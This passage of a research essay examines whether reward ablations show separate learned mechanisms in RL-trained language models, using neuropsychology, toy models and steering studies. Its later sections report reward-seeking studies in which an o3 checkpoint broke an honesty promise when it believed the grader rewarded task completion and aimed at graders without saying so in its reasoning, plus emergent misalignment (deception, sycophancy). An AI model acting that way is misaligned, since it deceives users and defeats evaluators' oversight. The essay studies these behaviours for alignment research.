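where θ_x and θ_y are the parameters of the two trained models and λ runs from 0 to 1. Changing λ gives a range of trade-offs without further training, and Ramé and colleagues conclude that the results are Pareto-optimal. With only two reward terms, the ingredients are the two models from a leave-one-out ablation, so researchers who have them can trace this curve almost for free.

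The method relies on linear mode connectivity. According to *Self-Soupervision* (2026), two models have this property if averaging their parameters, with any weights, gives a model at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. The paper lists training on different rewards as one of the few cases where this is known to hold, and states that not all models can be mixed.

It would be easy to take a successful soup as proof that each reward taught a separate skill, which the average then combined. But averaging can succeed in a model with nothing to separate. Suppose a model has one adjustable number θ, and its two rewards are

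x = −(θ − 1)² and y = −(θ + 1)².

Training on x gives θ = 1, and training on y gives θ = −1. Each model scores 0 on its own reward and −4 on the other, so the two models average −2 on each reward. Averaging their parameters gives θ = 0, which scores −1 on both rewards. This is better than −2 and also Pareto-optimal, even though the single parameter θ controls both scores.

The soup works here because both rewards are concave, meaning that they fall more steeply the farther they are from their peaks. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) gives a similar explanation for models that generate driving scenarios. It assumes that both rewards are strongly concave near the trained models, and proves a limit on how far an average of those models can fall short of the best result. That argument does not require the rewards to act on separate parts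 of the network.

How well averaging works also depends on things other than the behaviours, such as the amount of pretraining. *Diffract* (2026) averaged models that had received further training on different kinds of text, such as mathematics and instructions. After 20 billion tokens of pretraining, the averages did worse than a straight line between the two models' scores would predict. After 400 billion they roughly matched the line, and after 4 trillion they beat it, more clearly in the larger model. More pretraining might make skills more separable, or it might just put the models in a smoother region of parameter space, and these results can't show which. Even the good averages did worse than models trained directly on a mixture of the texts.

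A failed average is equally hard to interpret. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), averaging worked between some models trained by different methods but failed between those trained with RIFT and DPO. The prediction error on correct answers to mathematics problems rose from 3.82 to 8.64 as the mixture moved towards DPO. That measure penalises DPO's longer solutions, but according to the paper, the average fails even allowing for this. Both methods were used to train mathematical reasoning, so an average of two reward-trained models could also fail without their behaviours being entangled.

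## Does a clean pattern of selective drops show separate mechanisms?

Suppose researchers have trained enough seeds, used scorers that took no part in training, tried other combinations of reward terms, and checked that the task doesn't impose the pattern by itself. Removing each reward term still lowers only the behaviour that term rewards. This might mean that the full run has a separate part for each behaviour. Psychologists have long argued about inferences of this kind, mostly from the effects of brain damage, and their debate is the best source of arguments for and against this one.

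### The case for separate parts

When a patient with brain damage loses one ability but keeps another, neuropsychologists call this a dissociation. A single dissociation is weak evidence that the two abilities rely on separate mechanisms, because the lost ability may be harder. For example, if long division and counting both relied on one general ability, mild damage to it would impair long division before it impaired counting.

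In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that researchers need a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage harms A and spares B, and another harms B and spares A. Monkeys with temporal lobe damage did badly on visual tasks but not on touch tasks. To show that the damage was specific to vision, Teuber wanted another lesion with the opposite effect. In a well-known example from human memory, the patient H.M. could repeat a short list of digits but could hardly form lasting new memories. K.F., whom Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described in 1970, could repeat only one or two digits but had normal long-term learning. Differences in task difficulty can't explain both patients, since each did well on the task the other failed.

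Saul Sternberg generalised the idea in 2001 and called it separate modifiability. Two processes A and B are separately modifiable if one factor changes A and leaves B alone, while another factor changes B and leaves A alone. The factors needn't involve damage. One of Sternberg's examples is signal detection theory, which treats people's ability to tell a faint signal from noise as separate from their willingness to report one. A stronger signal changes the first, and a different payoff for false alarms changes the second. Sternberg also wanted positive evidence that each factor left the other process unchanged, which an equivalence test can provide.

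A clean ablation table fits this definition well. The factors are the presence or absence of each reward term, and every pair of terms gives a double dissociation, so a reward with ten terms would give 45 of them. If the model's behaviours relied heavily on shared mechanisms, all 90 off-target changes would be very unlikely to come out near zero, whereas separate mechanisms would readily explain that pattern.

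Even in neuropsychology, though, a double dissociation doesn't by itself establish separate systems. In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Shallice defended double dissociations as evidence, but warned against inferring separate systems merely because separate systems would produce them. Researchers also have to assume that damage removes something without reorganising the rest, and that the patients they compare had similarly organised minds before the damage.

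### Double dissociations without separate parts

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner showed in 1988 that even a double dissociation can come from a single process. Suppose the only thing that varies between models is how cautious they are:

| Caution | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 | 90 |
| Medium | 90 | 90 |
| High | 90 | 70 |

Suppose a model's safety and helpfulness scores both depend on how cautious it is, and the full run produces a medium level of caution. Removing the safety reward makes the model less cautious, which lowers only its safety score. Removing the helpfulness reward makes it more cautious, which lowers only its helpfulness score. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though both drops come from changes in the same variable.

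Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test, called reversed association, in which two scores must move together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. A single quantity can't produce both patterns if each score only ever rises or only ever falls as that quantity increases. A reward ablation can pass this test if researchers include the untrained model. If that model scored 70 on both measures, full training would have raised both scores, while one ablated run would score higher than the other on one measure and lower on the other measure. At least two things must then vary between the models, so differences in a single level of caution couldn't explain the results. This is a useful but modest finding about networks with billions of parameters, and it doesn't show whether either thing corresponds to a part of the network.

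David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) used a neural network that had learned to read aloud twenty concrete and twenty abstract words by way of their meanings. One set of connections led from the letters to the meaning, and a second set, the "clean-up" connections, pulled a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one. Damage to the first set hurt abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up connections hurt concrete words more. Yet the network had no component dedicated to either kind of word. Concrete words relied more on the clean-up connections because their meanings had more features. The network's parts did have different jobs, but nobody could have identified those jobs from the concrete and abstract word scores alone. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects, so it was risky to draw conclusions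 from single patients.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the method on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip from early Atari and Apple computers, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were essential to only one game, such as Donkey Kong. Those transistors carry out small general operations, such as steps in adding numbers, which one game happened to need at start-up and the others didn't, so their selective effect doesn't show that they are specialised for that game.

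A defender of the method could blame both results on careless labels, arguing that the damage did reveal real differences in what the parts do and that better tasks might have shown what those differences were. This argument is somewhat persuasive for Plaut's network, but much less so for reward ablations, because they don't damage anything.

### Damage and retraining are different experiments

A lesion alters a finished system, and what the system can still do afterwards is evidence of how it works. In a leave-one-out ablation, researchers instead train another model from the same starting model with one reward removed, so each row of the table describes a different model with a different training history.

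Leaving one reward out of training is like having a pupil skip French lessons. The pupil will know less French than classmates and about as much algebra. This shows that a school can teach algebra without French, but it isn't evidence about how French and algebra are arranged in the brain of a pupil who learned both.

The same thing can happen in a network small enough to solve by hand. Let the network have one shared internal value h and two output weights, a and b, with

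politeness = a × h and accuracy = b × h.

The reward for each behaviour is highest when its score is 1, and falls with the square of the distance from 1. Training starts at h = 1 and a = b = 0 and moves in small steps in the direction that raises the reward fastest. The results, with two kinds of damage for comparison, are:

| Model | Politeness | Accuracy | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
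| Retrained without the politeness reward | 0 | 1 | 1.27 |
| Retrained without the accuracy reward | 1 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Full run, then h halved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Full run, then a halved | 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 |

Each of the two retrained models loses only the behaviour whose reward was removed. But in the full run both behaviours pass through h, and damaging h harms them equally. The ablation cannot detect this sharing because retraining adapts h to whichever behaviour is still rewarded. Damaging parts of the finished network reveals both the shared part and the separate ones.

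That adjustment also weakens the argument from luck. A brain-damaged patient's preserved ability B is informative because nothing was done to maintain it. In a reward ablation, training keeps rewarding B throughout and repairs any early harm, as if every patient had intensive therapy for all abilities except one. We should expect B to survive under many internal arrangements, so 90 small off-target changes are much less surprising than they look.

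Neuropsychologists also compare different individuals, such as H.M. and K.F., assuming that most human brains develop in a similar way. This assumption is less safe for trained models, and *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives an extreme example. Zhong ran GRPO 60 times on the same 2-billion-parameter chat model, using the same prompts in the same order, and asked the model to choose its own reward for each answer. Before this training, the model always identified itself correctly. Afterwards, the identities it gave ranged from a rival company's model to the "Guardian Angel of China", and some of the trained models claimed to have feelings. This was a toy project, and letting a model grade itself probably magnifies small differences between runs. Ordinary reward terms constrain a model much more, but the constraint is on its scores, and two models can reach the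 same scores in different ways.

### A double dissociation made with rewards

In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) claims a double dissociation from altered rewards. Prasad trained simulated agents to reach a goal and made them behave in ways that resemble seven psychological disorders. For each of six disorders, Prasad added one term to the reward. For the seventh, impulsivity, Prasad lowered the discount factor so that later rewards counted for less. Most of the experiments used simple grid worlds, but Prasad repeated three of the disorders in a three-dimensional environment where the agent saw only pixels.

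In that environment, the "depression" term penalised the agent for every step forward, and the "addiction" term rewarded it for being on a "drug" object. Prasad measured the share of actions that moved the agent forward and the share of time it spent on the drug. Averaged over five seeds, the strongest penalty reduced forward movement from 73% to zero and left drug use at zero. The addiction term raised drug use from zero to between 63% and 78%, depending on the size of the reward, and forward movement reportedly stayed at its normal level. Prasad calls this a clean double dissociation.

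The appendix gives fuller results from three seeds:

| Added term | Forward moves (%) | Time on drug (%) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 0 | +1 |
| Effort cost 0.01 | 72 | 0 | +1 |
| Effort cost 0.03 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Effort cost 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Drug bonus 0.1 | 47 | 79 | −1 |
| Drug bonus 0.3 | 49 | 78 | −1 |
| Drug bonus 0.6 | 65 | 74 | −1 |

Two of the three drug bonuses cut forward movement by about a third, although the text beside the table reports no change. The main text also reports both a slight rise in forward movement to 76% and a suppression of about 10%, which are hard to reconcile. The 65% in the last row fits the suppression. With so few seeds, the true effect is uncertain, but it is not clearly zero.

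The other half of the dissociation has a more basic problem, which is that the environment contains the drug object only when Prasad is testing addiction. Agents with the effort cost therefore could not have used the drug, whatever the effort cost did to them. Even if the drug had been present, an agent that never moves forward wouldn't have reached it. One of the two off-target cells was bound to be zero, but a double dissociation requires that both be able to change.

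Another weakness is that each measure counts exactly what its reward term penalises or rewards. The return column, which neither term targets directly, shows no dissociation, because both terms stopped the agent from reaching its goal except at the lowest effort cost.

Even if Prasad fixed all of this and found the same result, the study would still have no full run, since no agent in the comparison learned under both terms. Showing that one agent has separate parts for moving and for seeking drugs would require an agent that had learned about both. Prasad attributes the patterns to "the *reward structure*", which is a better conclusion and a more careful one than the phrase "double dissociation" suggests.

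Prasad did combine terms in the grid worlds, and they interacted strongly. With the "mania" setting alone, the agent died in lava in 70% or 82% of episodes, depending on the setting's strength. Adding even the milder of two impulsivity settings reduced this to zero. Prasad suggests that dying in lava took several committed steps, which a short-sighted agent wouldn't make.

In another experiment, Prasad took the most severely affected agents, removed the added reward term, and continued training them, rather than training new agents without the term. The addicted agents stopped using the drug at once. But the depressed agents moved forward only 20% of the time, while agents that had never had the effort cost did so 35% to 81% of the time, depending on the environment. More training might have closed the gap, but when training stopped, agents with the same current reward behaved differently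 because of their histories. A leave-one-out table contains only models that never had the missing term, so a developer can't use it to predict what would happen if the term were withdrawn later.

### Why training can be selective without parts

A simple equation shows how rewards can change behaviours selectively whatever the model looks like inside. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as politeness, and let A be the answer's advantage. If a small training step changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, with step size η, the average amount of the trait changes by

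Δ(average s) = η Cov(s, A).

This covariance is the main term of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a trait. If the reward is a sum of terms, the covariance is also a sum, ignoring GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, so removing one reward term removes one covariance. The immediate effect is perfectly selective if politeness varies with the politeness reward and is uncorrelated with the other rewards. These correlations are properties of the model's answers, and many internal arrangements could produce them.

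*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this account under GRPO. In a simulated policy small enough for exact calculation, the reward depended on an action's quality, and the trait was only correlated with quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, and its changes closely matched the Price equation.

A similar equation works reasonably well at a larger scale. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two measurements of the model before reinforcement learning to predict how a behaviour will spread: how common the behaviour already is, and how far its rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group of answers. The behaviour's log-odds, log(p/(1−p)) for probability p, then grow in proportion to that reward advantage. The starting frequency matters a great deal. A total increase of 7 in log-odds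 would take a behaviour from 1% to 92% of answers, but one that started at 0.01% would reach only 10%.

The report predicted the gain on each reward component across 318 training runs, using a learning constant fitted on a single run. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, so the predictions accounted for about 62% of the variation. These were gains from training, not drops from ablation, but the two are closely related. The predictions used no information about the model's internal parts, and a pattern that can be predicted without such information is poor evidence about those parts.

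The same equation favours any trait that covaries positively with reward, including very general ones. For example, a habit of working out what the grader scores and then supplying it could covary positively with every reward term.

### One disposition behind all the drops

Suppose a model has learned only a general habit of providing whatever its grader scores. "Habit" and "aim" describe the model's behaviour here and don't imply feelings or a particular component. In the full run, the grader scores politeness and accuracy, so the model provides both. In the run without the politeness reward, politeness never raises the score, so the model learns to provide only accuracy. The ablation table would have a perfect diagonal, even though all the models in it have the same disposition and differ only in what they have learned about their graders.

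| Test | A separate disposition to be polite | A disposition to satisfy the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Full run, ordinary prompts | Polite | Polite |
| Model trained without the politeness reward | Less polite | Less polite |
| Full run, after it comes to believe that the grader ignores politeness | Polite | Less polite |

The ablation covers only the first two rows, where the two accounts make the same predictions. Researchers must change what the finished model believes about its grader to distinguish between them.

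In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They train two copies of one model on different sets of synthetic documents, written to look like ordinary pretraining text. One set implies that the grader prefers one behaviour and that another authority, such as the users or the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other set swaps the two preferences. The model is a reward-seeker to the extent that the copies then behave differently, in line with what each believes about the grader. They use documents rather than statements in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test.

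They applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task (%) | Believes the grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference |
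|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87 | 9 | 78 |

By the late checkpoint, the model's honesty in this test depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would score well. Højmark and colleagues also used 14 coding evaluations to test beliefs about trivial style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader over other authorities. Its preference changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so training did more than make the model more responsive to documents in general. In a separate experiment with the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in a version trained to exploit its tests.

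There are reasons for caution. The trend in the o3 run varied from one evaluation to another. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made promise-breaking much rarer than before, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect.

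Researchers have also begun to study when training favours a general disposition like this one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Such measurements could help test the so far mostly qualitative arguments about why a trait spreads.

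An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and those that use a skill specific to the task. A specific skill improves mostly through practice in its own environment. Reasoning about reward is useful in every environment, so each environment can reinforce it for the others. In simulations, adding more environments let reward-seeking become dominant even when it started out rarer. This depended on assuming that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the specific skills do. The post describes some of its other simplifications as unrealistic, such as the assumption that learning a specific skill never helps the reward-seeking approach. One reader objected that reward-seeking might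 not be worth learning if it only works through those skills.

This hypothesis concerns variety in environments, not variety in reward terms. A small model trained to copy charts under four reward terms still has only one kind of task. It may gain little from representing a grader, or have little capacity to do so, so four specific habits seem more likely. A single disposition is more plausible in a large model trained on thousands of tasks with different graders, which is the kind of model whose dispositions people most want to audit.

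General dispositions other than reward-seeking could also produce a clean diagonal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least as plausible. Together, this work makes a single disposition a serious alternative explanation whenever someone infers separate dispositions from an ablation table. It doesn't show that any given model has such a disposition, so a researcher who suspects one has to test that model.

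### What separate modifiability does establish

A clean table with good measures and enough seeds shows that the behaviours can be trained separately under this recipe. Starting from this model, with these prompts and this algorithm, developers can get accuracy with or without politeness. This might have been impossible if the starting model had nearly always combined the two. The table also answers Sternberg's question for the training process, by showing that the effects of the reward terms are separately modifiable, whether or not the finished model's mechanisms are.

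Developers can use that result directly if they are going to retrain. If a clean ablation shows that removing the brevity reward leaves a model's caution about dangerous requests intact, a team can reasonably expect a new model trained from the same starting point without that reward to be cautious. But the team might instead train the finished model further to write longer answers, which the ablation didn't test. If brevity and caution depend on a shared part, as both behaviours depended on h in the small network, the extra training could change both. If the model was cautious only because it had learned that its grader scored caution, further training under a grader that ignores caution could remove it. The team would have to experiment on the finished model to find out whether its caution survives.

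## What experiment would support a claim about learned structure?

To support the claim that a model holds its behaviours separately, researchers need an experiment that would probably turn out differently if the claim were false. They have to write down what each rival account predicts before training anything, and test the finished model as well as retrain it. The study described here is hypothetical, but most of its parts come from existing experiments.

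### Three accounts of one model

Suppose developers use GRPO to train a model to answer factual questions, with three reward terms. A program scores accuracy against an answer key. A word count scores brevity. A judge model scores admitting uncertainty, by checking whether the answer expresses doubt on questions that the starting model usually got wrong. The full run improves on all three, and at least three accounts could explain what it learned:

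- **Separate dispositions:** the model has one tendency to be accurate, another to be brief and another to admit uncertainty.
- **One shared disposition:** the model has become more careful in general, and carefulness produces all three behaviours.
- **Grader-pleasing:** the model supplies whatever it believes its grader scores.

The table gives the predictions of each account in its pure form. Bold marks a prediction that differs from the one for separate dispositions.

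| Test | Separate dispositions | One shared disposition | Grader-pleasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the uncertainty reward | Only admitting uncertainty falls | **All three fall a little, or none does** | Only admitting uncertainty falls |
| Train on the uncertainty reward alone | Only admitting uncertainty rises | **All three rise** | Only admitting uncertainty rises |
| Give the full run unfamiliar tasks | Each behaviour carries over to its own extent | **All three carry over or fade together** | **All three fade where nothing looks graded** |
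| Train the full run further to bluff on one subject | Only admitting uncertainty falls | **All three fall** | Only admitting uncertainty falls |
| Teach the full run that graders prefer confident answers | No change | No change | **Admitting uncertainty falls** |
| Weaken the full run's internal signal for uncertainty | Only admitting uncertainty falls | **All three fall** | No clear prediction |

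Leave-one-out covers only the first row, so it can't tell separate dispositions from grader-pleasing. The fifth row can.

A real model may fit more than one account. For example, a generally careful model might also have learned which careful habits earn a reward, and its result in the first row would then match the predictions of the other two accounts. Researchers should therefore set numerical thresholds for the table in advance, such as how many points count as a fall and how small a change counts as none. Where an account makes no clear prediction, it is better to leave the cell open than to fill it in after seeing the result.

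For the fifth row, researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method, training two copies of the full-run model on documents that make opposite claims about what graders like. With five seeds, this takes ten short fine-tuning runs. Reading the model's reasoning is not a good substitute. In Højmark and colleagues' targeted tests, two checkpoints of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts but reasoned openly about it in only 30% to 32%. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, so a negative result on factual questions wouldn't rule out reward-seeking on coding tasks.

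### Measures from outside the reward

The experiment also needs to measure each behaviour in a different way from its reward. For accuracy, people could check the claims in longer answers on new subjects. For brevity, readers could mark the sentences they would cut. For admitting uncertainty, the experiment could let the model hand any question to a specialist for a small penalty. A model that can predict its own errors should hand over the questions it is likely to get wrong, but one that has only learned to write "I'm not certain" may not.

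Researchers should also count refusals. A model that refuses more often will look both briefer and more cautious, and researchers could mistake this for a shared disposition.

### Placebo rewards

Deleting a reward term under GRPO also strengthens the remaining terms, so the ablation does more than remove that term. A placebo reward keeps the term's values in the total reward but makes them unrelated to what the model wrote.

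The simplest placebo is a constant, such as the average uncertainty score. Under GRPO, using a constant is the same as deleting the term, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant, and the spread of rewards doesn't change. A constant is useful only with methods that depend on the raw size of the reward, such as the chart study's search for drafts with a perfect score.

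Shuffling works better. For each prompt, researchers compute the real uncertainty scores and deal them out at random among the answers to that prompt. Take the earlier example of four answers with correctness scores of (1, 1, 0, 0) and format scores of (1, 0, 1, 0), where the gap in average advantage between correct and incorrect answers was 1.41 with both terms and 2 without format. If we shuffle the format scores instead, six arrangements are equally likely. One gives a gap of 2, one gives 0 and four give 1.41, so the average is

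(2 + 0 + 4 × 1.41)/6 ≈ 1.28.

In this example, shuffling weakens the push towards correctness by about 10%, whereas deletion strengthens it by 41%. The shuffle has to stay within each group, because moving scores between prompts would change how widely each group's scores are spread.

A shuffled score can still lose its scale during training. If the model stops admitting uncertainty, every answer scores zero, and shuffling the scores is again the same as deleting them. Yoking avoids this by giving the control run scores that another run earned. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), one copy of a model usually earned a reward for one particular answer, and a twin received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. In the three-reward study, each control run would see the same prompts as a full run and receive that run's uncertainty scores,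 step by step. The scores would then have the same average and spread as in the full run throughout training.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a gain that placebos fully reproduced. Agents were trained to predict text as an extra task during reinforcement learning. Those that predicted the correct text scored 69.3%, compared with 48.9% for agents that had only extra training passes. But agents that predicted shuffled text scored 76.0%, and those that predicted random words scored 73.4%. The content of the text therefore contributed nothing to the 20-point gain, which seems to have come from practice with the format. The extra task was a training target and not a reward term, so this result doesn't show how often reward terms would fail the same check.

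### What the runs cost

The table shows the number of training runs with five seeds per recipe. The full factorial leaves out the recipe with no reward, because under GRPO that recipe leaves the starting model unchanged.

| Design | Three terms | Four terms |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 20 | 25 |
| Half factorial | 20 | 40 |
| Full factorial | 35 | 75 |
| One yoked placebo per term, in addition | 15 | 20 |

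With three terms, the half factorial is a poor choice. It consists of the full run and the three single-term runs, and it mixes each term's main effect with the interaction between the other two. Researchers who have already done the leave-one-out ablation can complete the full factorial by adding 15 single-term runs. With the placebos, the whole study takes 50 runs. With four terms, the half factorial is more attractive because it does not mix main effects with pairwise interactions and needs 35 fewer runs than the full design.

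With only five seeds, a two-sided paired permutation test cannot reach the usual 5% significance threshold. The test pairs runs by seed and calculates how often randomly swapping the condition labels within pairs would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. A sixth pair would lower the minimum to about 3%. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which compares random with correct rewards, two conditions tested on five blocks of seeds differed by 35.7 points in average gain. Three of five runs had very large gains under one condition and none did under the other, but p was 0.25.

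Few teams could afford to train a large model 50 times. They could run the factorial on a small model and do only the full run on the large one, since the remaining tests all start from a trained model. But the results about interactions may not carry over to the large model.

### Do the behaviours travel together?

The generalisation test checks whether training one behaviour in one setting changes other behaviours elsewhere. In a large OpenAI study of this kind, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded fifteen beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training.

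The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. In a stricter test, a model rewarded only on conversations about health did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Separate habits would be unlikely to transfer this broadly.

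Jagadeesh and colleagues also controlled well for the reward by training another model on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness and instruction following. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, whereas the model trained with the trait rewards improved significantly on seven. The conversations alone therefore don't explain the gains.

Other results suggest that the sharing is only partial. Across several OpenAI models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of 0.107, which is weak but more than chance would produce. One common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. The trained model also gained 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 on a software engineering test, so some of the improvement may have been in general competence.

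Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, but this doesn't account for the whole effect, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when both models had answered. Grader-pleasing is harder to rule out, since a model that had learned that graders like honest, cautious answers would also do well on evaluations with graders. The model still did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, but the average gain was 3.6 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not change the model's beliefs about its grader, and their error bars reflect variation across test samples, not across training runs.

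Harmful training can generalise in a similar way. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated prompts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 such datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on prompts outside the training subject. The scores below are averages over the datasets. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the behaviour became as common as possible.

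| Model | All eight | Deception | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.730 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In Ministral, every behaviour in the table got much worse. In Gemma-4-31B, deception was almost the only one that changed. Deception was already common before training, so 0.425 corresponds to between 13 and 23 percentage points. Neither fully separate behaviours nor one general level of misalignment fits all four rows. A single overall rate hides these differences. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models with identical rates on the usual eight-question test, and in 68% of the pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

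Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the change. But each combination of model and dataset had only one seed, and the near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from the training method, which adjusted attention in only 16 of the model's 64 layers.

Researchers still disagree about why emergent misalignment happens. Some think the training strengthens a "misaligned persona" already present in the model, some point to the intentions the data imply, and others to the training process itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict scores on individual questions from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) asks whether the spread of misalignment is surprising, given which prompts the original model represents similarly.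 If it isn't, much of the structure that a generalisation test finds existed before the training.

Behaviours that don't share a disposition can also change together because they occurred together in the starting model's answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found that the Price equation closely tracks such side effects, both in its simulated policy and in language models trained with GRPO.

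The order of training can matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with different targets, and then let them choose between 276 pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably when the two targets shared a colour or shape. The mazes were toy environments, but the results suggest that developers who introduce accuracy, brevity and uncertainty rewards in stages should test more than one order before describing what the rewards teach.

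### Changing one behaviour inside the model

The intervention test disturbs the model's internal signal for one behaviour and checks the others. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way of finding a trait in these numbers. They ran the model with instructions to be, for example, evil or kind, and took the difference between the average activations. Adding a multiple of that difference steers the model:

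h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original activation, v is the vector and α sets the strength. In the three-reward study, researchers would find a vector for each behaviour in the full run, steer with each one, and record all three held-out measures. Separate dispositions predict large changes on the diagonal of this table and small ones elsewhere. The important difference from an ablation table is that every row comes from the same trained model.

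Vectors that point in different directions can still have overlapping effects on behaviour, so checking their directions is not enough. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found vectors for five traits in an agent. The vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, with cosine similarities of at most 0.086, but their effects on behaviour overlapped heavily. The table gives each effect in standard deviations.

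| Vector | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | **0.94** | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | **0.62** | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | **−0.52** | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | **0.40** |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Each vector affected at least one other trait as much as its own, or more. Yap concludes that the model has one main disposition, to act independently or to ask the user, and that the five traits are variations on it.

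The measures weaken this conclusion. An agent counts as autonomous if it never asks the user anything, so an agent that does nothing gets the top autonomy score. The persistence and risk-taking vectors mostly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions, which probably explains why they have the largest effects on autonomy. Risk-taking is the share of tool calls that run code or write files, and a question to the user counts as a tool call, so an agent can score higher just by asking fewer questions. Yap acknowledges that the measures may cause some of the overlap. The experiment also covers only one model and 50 scenarios.

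A more secure result from Yap is that the activations predicted risk-taking about as well as tool use (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), but steering with the risk-taking vector never made the agent act more boldly. A signal can therefore predict a behaviour without controlling it, so finding separate signals for accuracy, brevity and uncertainty would not show that the model uses them separately.

Other studies disagree about how independent such vectors are. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60, but steering with the "nervous" vector changed nervousness more than carelessness. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work in which nearly perpendicular trait vectors could be added together, and other work in which the vectors for the Big Five personality traits depended on one another. *What Models Express, Suppress, and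 Resist* (2026) argues that a map describes traits better than a set of independent sliders. It combined traits in pairs and found that they interfered only when steering could easily change both, while traits that the model already showed by default stayed stable.

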